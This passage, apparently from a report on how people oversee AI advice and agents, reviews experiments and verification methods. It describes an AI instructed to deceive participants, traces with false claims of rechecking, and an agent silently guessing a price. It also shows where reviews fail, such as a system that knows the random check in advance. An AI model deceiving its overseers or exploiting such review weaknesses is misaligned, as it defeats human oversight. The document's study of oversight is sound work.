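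That figure is partly due to the choice of question. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimated the rate of switching by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer. This averaged 40%, and people still switched to the bad adviser's answer clearly more often than that. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Of the people who had received feedback, 21% switched to the bad adviser's answer, which was not significantly above chance. But nearly half of those without feedback gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

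#### Noticing errors without losing trust

People noticed at least some of the errors. Before the last question in the second experiment, students were less likely to accept false claims than true ones, even without feedback. Afterwards, they also rated the good adviser as wrong less often than the bad one. But on the last question they relied on both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

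Feedback did not fully close this gap. Students in the first experiment rated the bad adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7 but still mostly followed its advice. The AI had instructions to mislead them, yet they considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. An operator who mistakes deliberate deception for honest error may correct the individual errors and leave the system running.

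Participants' trust in the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, they went with its answer in 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had any track record. A good record raised that share only slightly, if at all, while a mixed one lowered it. An operator's trust in a new assistant may therefore depend little on its past performance.

#### One-line hints and conversations

The hints in the third experiment resemble the short answers of a low-bandwidth oracle, because each presented one answer as correct without giving reasons. On the last question, hints persuaded people 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. This supports the idea that a narrow channel leaves less room for manipulation.

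But people also had more trouble telling true claims from false ones when the AI gave a hint than when they had a conversation with it. On the first four questions without feedback, people who initially disagreed with the AI came to accept 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones after a conversation, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.93. With hints, they accepted 25% of true claims and 32% of false ones, a sensitivity of effectively zero. Conversations gave people arguments in which they could find mistakes, while hints gave them only an answer.

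This advantage of true claims depended on how sure people already were. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth was 17 percentage points more persuasive when the participant was 90% confident, but only about one point more at 50%. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

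#### AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the AI adviser was GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. A human adviser's record made no significant difference. Human advisers often knew little about the question and made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the truth, so poor explanations may have undone the benefit of being right.

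On that last question, the advisers argued for the truth about half the time.

| Adviser | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | −0.03 |

People leaned towards accepting what the AI argued but showed no such leaning with human advisers. They also seemed worse at telling true claims from false ones when the adviser was an AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants were not told whether their adviser was an AI or a human, although 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, so the result may partly reflect longer and better arguments rather than a special trust in machines.

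The experiment had no human adviser who was always wrong, and all participants received feedback. It therefore can't show whether people would keep trusting a consistently wrong person as they do a consistently wrong AI.

### Trained crews and online participants

Licensed operators know their plant, work in teams and have instruments that don't depend on the assistant. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments worked alone, could not look anything up and earned nothing extra for a right answer. The students in the formaldehyde study fall somewhere between these groups, since they had gauges and procedures but most had little experience of running a plant.

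The formaldehyde students were less aware of the situation with AI support, whereas the nuclear crews were more aware with more automation. The crews' training may explain part of the contrast, but the two experiments also used different tasks, kinds of support and measures of awareness, so it is unclear from them how much is due to training.

The exact percentages from the students and online adults don't apply to a control room, because a crew that can read a pressure gauge will not accept 89% of false claims about the pressure. The crews' results don't transfer to untrained readers either. Showing which interlock is blocking a pump helps only someone who knows what the interlock is for, so the rise in awareness among people who understand the plant doesn't show that untrained readers would benefit too.

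Expertise may also protect people less than they expect. In Jones and colleagues' data, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting the AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it somewhat better. This is weak evidence about professionals, because only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". But a licensed operator is an expert on one plant, and when judging an AI agent's report on a software fault in the control system, they may know little more about the fault than the students knew about their physics questions.

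Feedback probably matters for trained crews too, because they can't learn from training which of an assistant's answers were right. They can often get that feedback themselves, for example by opening a valve and watching the pressure respond, but they can't check a report that no action was needed this way. It is less certain that crews would notice individual errors and keep trusting the assistant, as the students did, because plants train staff to report and review errors.

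Neither the nuclear experiment on degree of automation nor the formaldehyde studies gave operators wrong advice, and Jones and colleagues did not test licensed operators. How often a trained crew would follow a wrong AI message about its own plant therefore remains unknown. Instructors could find out by including some wrong suggestions in simulator training. Telling the crew afterwards which suggestions were wrong would also provide the feedback that the students needed.

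## Displays meant to help the operator check

When operators can't judge an answer from the answer alone, designers can add an explanation, citations, screenshots or a *trace*, a step-by-step account of what an AI agent did. These additions could help operators find errors, or they could just make both right and wrong answers more convincing. In nuclear simulators, crews did better when displays showed how individual controls worked, but not when displays showed what an automated agent was doing.

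### When an explanation helps

By 2023, dozens of experiments on AI explanations had produced confusing results. Fok and Weld (2023) proposed in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's recommendation.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The person must decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes or no. Someone who sees only "yes" must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, however, because another path may exist. If the person instead wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them does little to show that. Fok and Weld expect the explanation to help only if the AI draws the shortest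 path to each exit. Similarly, an agent's statement that it chose the cheapest supplier is hard to check without the other suppliers' prices.

Most explanations in the experiments instead highlighted the words or factors that had most influenced the AI. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can settle that Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighting the enthusiastic sentences in a film review doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the film, because the review may end by calling it terrible. Highlights of this second kind can represent the AI's reasoning faithfully and still be useless for checking its conclusion. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. That seems right for mazes and film reviews, but not for an agent's report on its own work, where the operator needs to check what the agent did.

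Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

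In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) predicted that people would check an AI's answer when the benefit outweighed the effort. They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 participants. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but they did on hard ones, because following a drawn path was much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to read or when participants were paid more for correct answers.

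Leaving aside needless rejections, a check is worth making when

q × h × L > k

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, h is the chance that the check will reveal it, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer and k is the cost of the check. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a review catches 60% of them, and each one that slips through takes an hour to repair. The review saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes on average, so someone who skips a five-minute review is behaving sensibly. If the repair takes ten hours, the same review saves 18 minutes. A good display lowers k or raises h. A bad one leaves both alone and makes the reader think that q is smaller than it is.

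### More convincing or easier to check

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people recruited online checked answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI. People who saw explanations took 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 for those who saw paragraphs and 46 for those who could open the article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, even though about 30% were wrong.

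*HoT* (2025) tested coloured highlights that link facts in a question to where the AI's reasoning uses them. Sixty-three students judged answers with or without the highlights, and the highlights cut the average judging time from 62 seconds to 47.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave five groups of 25 people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, most of which were too hard for them to solve. Each group saw a different display, and half of the AI's answers were wrong.

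The table gives the shares of wrong answers and of right answers that people rejected, along with sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from the published averages. A higher c means people were more inclined to accept answers.

| Study and display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues: full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
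| Retrieved paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| *HoT*: plain reasoning | 72% | 21% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Highlighted reasoning | 55% | 16% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 46% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 46% | 25% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 49% | 34% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 42% | 26% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
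| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the animal study, people could tell right answers from wrong ones almost equally well with all three displays. The AI explanation mostly made them more willing to accept answers, so they caught about half as many errors as with the retrieved paragraphs. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, and it usually did so even when the answer was wrong. They had also told participants that a different AI would check the answer. Participants who believed this had a fairly good reason to accept the answer, so a more honest label might have reduced the effect.

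Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning trace raised d′, the measure of that ability, at least as much, because people accepted more right answers with it and no more wrong ones. The arguments for and against are still the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is the main danger, since people accepted 47% of wrong answers with them and 54% with the answer alone. But with only about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, that gap could easily be chance. Every d′ in the study was low, so people who couldn't work out a problem themselves learned little from any of the displays about whether the answer was right.

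Readers are poor judges of which display works. They called the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other display, but rejected the fewest wrong answers when shown these arguments.

AI explanations also did worse than source passages in an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). People who read a mistaken ChatGPT explanation judged claims less accurately than they would have by guessing, while people who read retrieved passages about the same claims were right 54% of the time.

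Citations can improve judgment when they lead to something the reader can check, as Fok and Weld's argument predicts. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim about data. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who had these citations rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. Showing the program code instead was less effective at exposing incorrect claims, presumably because the code was harder to read.

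### When a longer trace causes suspicion

A display can also shift the criterion towards rejecting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied five overseers, all language models, which made 4,551 judgments about restaurant recommendations. In one task, the user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The wrong recommendation is too expensive, and one of the displayed review excerpts complains about an $80 meal. The researchers changed only the trace shown with the recommendation, which ranged from nothing to an eight-step account. For wrong recommendations, the eight-step account included a false statement that the assistant had rechecked the price.

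The overseers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the trace. But when the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, the overseers rejected 39% of the right recommendations with no trace and 60% with the longest one. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. That small rise means little, because d′ depends heavily on a statistical correction when hit rates are so close to 100%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the overseers became more suspicious, not because they became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

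With the longest trace, naming the restaurant in each excerpt cut one model's needless rejections from 96% to 65% and another's from 58% to 30%. Without the names, an overseer could read that a meal was expensive but not where. About 60% of the needless rejections gave this kind of reason, and none did once the names were added. The names let overseers use the same evidence to check the recommendation. Longer traces still made three of the five models more likely to reject recommendations, while two Claude Opus models changed little.

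No people judged these recommendations, so the study doesn't show that a long trace would make a human operator more suspicious. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible. A trace may do more harm when the overseer has only the trace, or when the error is hard to spot in it.

### Reviewing what an agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people looking for such buried errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

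#### The guessed ticket price

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and followed them in the system's standard trace, which shows the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They could also change the plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that timed out or broke down, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve questions about aquarium tickets wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart when the agent had added only two.

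The aquarium question was how much a family would save by buying annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they visited four times in a year. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old. The calculation is simple:

Saving = 4 × (2a + y + t) − m

Here, a is the price of an adult ticket, y and t are the prices for the older and younger child, and m is the cost of the passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. If the estimate for the five-year-old is $5 too high, the saving comes out $20 too high. The result still looks plausible, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the problem because the arithmetic is right. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the correct answer.

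Other choices were hidden in the calculation too. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this and variously wanted to use the average, highest or weekend price. The family needs eight adult tickets over the year, so a $5 difference in the adult price changes the saving by $40. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one of them because of a question from the system.

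Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Many read the final answer first and opened the trace only if something looked wrong. This saves time when errors make the answer look strange, but readers can miss a plausible error, such as a guessed ticket price. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

#### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

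In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. They could also see the full trace at any time. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The *citation* display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, each marked as met or not, and the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

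| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest, partly because participants using it went back to the full trace more often. On wrong results, participants made only six more correct judgments with it than with the flowchart, and each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The scoring also differed, because participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and this counted as correct for both wrong results shown with the citation display but for only one of the two shown with each other display.

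When participants accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, and another that they would have followed a similar process. But an agent can follow a good plan and still make a mistake carrying it out. For the aquarium question, the plan would be to look up the ticket and pass prices and subtract, and it would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. A sensible plan therefore makes people more willing to accept both right and wrong results. The flowchart showed mostly the plan, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it.

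Seeing evidence reassured participants in the same way. One accepted a wrong result because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. In *VArify* (2026), a study of people checking AI answers about food science, participants tended to read the answer first and then search the evidence for matching terms. One stopped after confirming "a couple of strings of information" because the answer looked right. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people were less likely to examine a model's reasoning when they agreed with its judgment, and they found omissions the hardest errors to detect.

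Removing the process from the display is not a good solution either. Participants felt lost when they saw requirements without the steps that led to them, and some found errors because a step was missing. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and which other sources it could have used, but a list of completed actions doesn't include this information.

#### The final interface

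For the third study, the researchers put the specification under the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the web.

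The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Values near 0.2 count as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Standard trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
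| Confidence after accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence after accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Accuracy rose by two judgments, from 35 correct out of 48 with the standard trace to 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that both came from right results that people had rejected when using the standard trace. People caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display, but they found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface.

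The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less sure of themselves after accepting a wrong result than after accepting a right one, so a manager could have sent the less confident approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface the difference disappeared, so that method would no longer work.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers marked requirements according to the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. The tick repeated the agent's mistake but looked like the result of an inspection. Many participants also checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

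Twelve people are too few to settle how well the interface works. If the 24 judgments of wrong results per display are treated as independent, the true difference in the share of errors people catch could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction. The interval for the difference in time includes zero. The interval for the difference in confidence, which comes from one of several subsets the researchers compared, barely excludes it. The study makes a very large improvement unlikely, but it can't rule out a useful improvement or a harmful effect.

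Small studies are better at showing how reviews go wrong than how often they do. The agent guessed the youth price in half of the aquarium attempts, and participants defended wrong answers by pointing to a sensible plan. Measuring how often this happens with newer agents, or with people outside a technology company, would take a much larger study.

Other redesigned traces have produced clearer gains. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about an agent's actions with the new display, compared with 145 seconds with an existing one. But these participants had specific questions and so knew what to look for, unlike the people who missed the guessed price. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that a visual trace helped people understand a coding agent's work and diagnose its errors better than conventional logs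 did. They built the trace from the agent's recorded actions because developers they had interviewed did not trust agents' own summaries. Using recorded actions avoids the problem with the green ticks, at least for errors that appear in the record.

### Linking a summary to testimony

In a trace review, the operator checks whether an agent's work supports its answer. To verify a summary, the operator has to check whether the source supports it and also find out what the summary leaves out. Citations in the summary don't help with omissions, because a missing fact has no citation.

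*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that starts from the source instead. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. The nine transcripts in the study average about 3,760 lines. A language model first lists the transcript's key facts, each with the page and line numbers of the supporting testimony. It then compares the list with the summary and scores each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. The lawyer can click any fact to see the testimony, and decides what to add or correct.

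The prototype can also show two summaries side by side. Colours distinguish facts that appear in both summaries from facts that appear in only one. A separate list gives the facts missing from both, which a lawyer could not find by comparing the summaries alone.

For each citation in a summary, the model judges whether it is accurate, whether it covers the statement and whether it is sufficient to support it. In one example, a summary describes a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentions the $10 million but not life insurance. Someone searching for the number would find it in the right place and probably move on. The prototype marks the citation as insufficient, which is a signal for the lawyer to read the testimony more carefully. But it also marks the citation as accurate and covered, and a hurried reader could take two good marks out of three as approval.

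The lawyer's final check meets Fok and Weld's standard well, because reading a few lines of testimony is quick and doesn't require trusting the AI. The search for omissions is weaker because a language model draws up the list of facts. If it overlooks an awkward admission on page 90, the prototype won't report it as missing from the summary. A similar model wrote the summary and might overlook the same things. A lawyer could test for this by reading a few random pages and looking for facts missing from the list. Farzi and colleagues describe the prototype without a user study, so it is not yet known whether lawyers catch more errors with it or only feel more certain that they have.

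## Checks that a person with limited time and knowledge can carry out

A lawyer who reads a few random pages of a transcript will probably miss an admission that appears on only one page. But for some other claims, one quick random check has at least an even chance of exposing a single wrong number among a million. A random check is more likely to catch a mistake whose effects spread widely, and an operator who knows this can often tell beforehand whether a check is worth making.

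### When checking is easier than finding

Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* explains the P versus NP problem in computer science, which is whether solutions that are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, are also easy to find. Most computer scientists believe that some are hard to find. That would suit an operator, who only has to check the solutions the system finds.

The advantage is greatest when the claim is that something exists. A checker can confirm that a maze has a way out by following a drawn path, but has to rule out every path to confirm that there is none. The claim that a program never crashes is hard to check for the same reason.

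A mathematical proof can rule out every alternative at once, but the proof may be hard to check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the journal's referees could not certify the whole proof, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several mathematicians worked for two months on the proof of that theorem that Andrew Wiles presented in June 1993 before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about another year to repair it.

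Good writing used to be some guide to good mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI has made that guide unreliable, because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Operators therefore need checks that depend on whether the claim is true, not on how well it is argued.

### Provers, verifiers and a test for matrix products

Computer scientists study such checks as an exchange between two parties. The *prover* makes a claim and answers questions about it, and may be far more capable than its questioner. The *verifier* has limited means, chooses what to check and then accepts or rejects the claim. A checking procedure needs two properties:

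- *Soundness*: Pr(accept a false claim) ≤ δ, whatever the prover does.
- *Completeness*: Pr(accept a true claim) ≥ 1 − γ, when the prover is honest.

Here δ and γ are error rates that the designer chooses, such as 5% and 10%. An operator who rejects everything has perfect soundness but no completeness, and one who accepts everything has the reverse. In signal detection terms, δ limits the share of errors the operator misses and γ limits the false-alarm rate. But experiments measure averages over the answers participants saw, while soundness has to hold for every false claim, even when the prover does its best to get it accepted.

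In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a test that shows how little computation a sound check can require. Suppose a system multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, and reports that AB = C. To check this directly, the operator would have to repeat the multiplication. In Freivalds' test, the operator instead draws a column r of random zeros and ones, with one entry for each column of B. The operator multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result to get A(Br), and compares this with Cr. If the reported product is right, the two always agree.

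For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product AB has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the system reports 13 instead of 12.

| Random r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

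Two of the four possible draws expose the error. The chance of exposing an error is at least one half for any wrong product, whatever its size. Let D = AB − C, so that A(Br) and Cr agree only when Dr = 0. If the product is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Suppose the operator has drawn every number in r except the kth. Choosing 1 instead of 0 for the kth number changes row j of Dr by that nonzero entry, so at most one of the two choices can make the row zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and five independent rounds with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

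The test saves more work on larger matrices. For 20 × 20 matrices, direct multiplication takes 15,600 additions and multiplications and five rounds of the test take 11,700, so the test is hardly worth using. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, direct multiplication takes about 2 billion and five rounds take about 30 million.

The operator can carry out the test without trusting the system or knowing how it found C. However, the operator has to draw r after the system has given its final answer. If the system had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, the second column of C in the example could contain any errors and still pass the test.

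### Spot checks on a schedule

Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and it breaks one of them. The organizer checks requirements against the records, picking each at random from all 20, so the same one can come up again. Each check misses the broken requirement with probability 19/20, and n checks all miss it with probability (19/20)ⁿ. It takes 59 checks to bring this below 5%. Checking each requirement once takes about a third of the work and is certain to find the problem. Picking at random without repeats takes fewer checks than picking with them, but 95% assurance still requires checking 19 of the 20.

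The number of passed checks needed depends on how likely each one is to expose a false claim.

| Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Passed checks needed for 95% assurance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Freivalds' test) | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Random checks work well when a single mistake would make a large share of the possible checks fail. In Freivalds' test of a matrix product, each check combines all the numbers in a row, so even one wrong entry among a million makes at least half of the possible checks fail. Random checks are less useful for the schedule, where a conflict affects only one of the 20 requirements and checking one at random would usually miss it.

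Random checks are also useful when the operator can tolerate a few mistakes. If 59 requirements chosen at random from a list of 10,000 all pass, the operator can reasonably conclude that fewer than about 5% of the list fails, by the same reasoning as the 3/N rule for track records. But those checks are very weak evidence that all 10,000 hold. An agent's claim to have read all 200 files is like the schedule, because nothing in the other 199 files would show that one was left unread. Software that compares the whole list of files with the execution log is a better check on such a claim than a person sampling the files.

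### When the person checking also makes mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop classical proof theory's assumption that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Their prover is a language model, and their verifier is a person who may misread a record or make an arithmetic mistake. They keep the model fixed and study what a person can conclude by questioning it, whereas other researchers train models to write solutions that are easier to check or have two models debate.

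The running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer asks whether a speaker named Lee can attend both sessions that list that name. The model has to point to the two entries. If one runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, the claim is false, no matter how good the model's explanation is.

#### The acceptance rule

Three numbers describe each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. The lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly is c, and the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer is a. Zhang and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that a false claim passes every check the person gets wrong. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

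q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. They accept the claim when the value reaches 1/δ. They reject it as soon as a check fails, or if they run out of rounds first. Rejection because they ran out of rounds means only that they haven't gathered enough evidence, not that the claim is false.

Suppose a person performs Freivalds' test correctly 98% of the time. Then q̄ = 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, and each passed test multiplies the evidence by about 1.96. With δ at 5%, the threshold is 20. The evidence reaches 14.8 after four passed tests and 29 after five, so the person accepts the result after the fifth.

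#### Two guarantees

If the claim is false, the person accepts it with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses:

Pr(accept | false claim) ≤ δ

This is because each round multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so on average the evidence doesn't grow. The same is true of a gambler's money in a fair game, where someone who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The limit holds even if the rounds aren't independent or the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

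If the claim is true and the model is honest, the claim survives whenever every answer is adequate and the person performs every check correctly. When K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold,

Pr(accept | true claim) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

Each extra round makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The table continues the example with c = 0.98 and a model that always answers adequately.

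| Rounds | Most often a false claim passes | Least often a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

Someone who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones can do so only with five rounds. If the checker were slightly less reliable, no number of rounds would meet both targets, and the designer would have to make each check easier to carry out or more likely to expose an error.

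#### Small checks, follow-up questions and revisions

Several small checks can be better than one complete check. Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of Freivalds' test on 20 × 20 matrices with a direct multiplication that takes the same total effort. They assume that a person does the direct multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so it may accept up to 6.2% of false claims, which is above the 5% target. The five rounds accept at most 3.3% of false claims and still accept 91% of true ones. This advantage depends on how tiring the direct multiplication is. If its assumed mental load is halved, it accepts at most 3.4% of false claims and accepts 96.6% of true ones.

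Organizers would rather follow up a suspicious entry than check requirements chosen at random. Following up suspicious entries can expose real conflicts, but nobody knows how often, so passing such a check adds no measurable evidence. Zhang and colleagues propose mixing these checks with random ones at a rate set in advance, and counting only the detection that the random checks guarantee. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, this is too slow to be practical. The organizer would need 332 passed checks if all were random, and 1,663 if only a fifth were.

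The guarantees also cover only one review of one fixed claim. If a system submits a revised answer after each rejection, each wrong answer has a chance of up to δ of being accepted. With δ at 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong answers is accepted could be as high as 64%. An operator who expects many revisions should start with a much smaller δ.

#### No human participants

The number c is the hardest to obtain. It has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model tells the truth but presents it confusingly, so a person's average success rate in a study is not enough. The simulations involved no people, so they provide no estimate of c.

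Language models played both roles instead. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers without a change and only 7 of 47 wrong ones. On questions from a harder exam, it accepted 24 of 96 correct answers (25%) and 134 of 417 wrong ones (32%), so its approval didn't indicate that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weaker model may have lacked the knowledge to check those claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. These verifiers chose their own questions and applied no evidence threshold, so the results don't test the theorems, but they show how easily questioning can become useless when nobody knows how likely the questions are to expose an error.

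### Three ways to accept a mathematical result

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematics faster than people could read it. People had good reasons to accept three of the results below, and the reasons were different for each.

#### A counterexample anyone can try

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn several numbers into several others by polynomial formulas. The *Jacobian determinant* is a quantity calculated from the map's derivatives. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026, work by the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample with three variables. Tao's blog post, What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), gives the map in full. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

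- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). A map that sends three points to the same place can't have an inverse, so the conjecture is false. Anyone who can work with fractions can check where the three points go. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

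The determinant takes more algebra, but a computer can calculate it in a moment. A checker can also test whether it equals −2 at a random point, choosing each of x, y and z at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,800. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it is not −2 everywhere, it will pass this test with probability at most 18/1,800, or 1%.

Tao writes that the verification is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Its coefficients must satisfy about 1,300 equations at once, and there are far fewer coefficients than equations. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

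#### A proof too long to read

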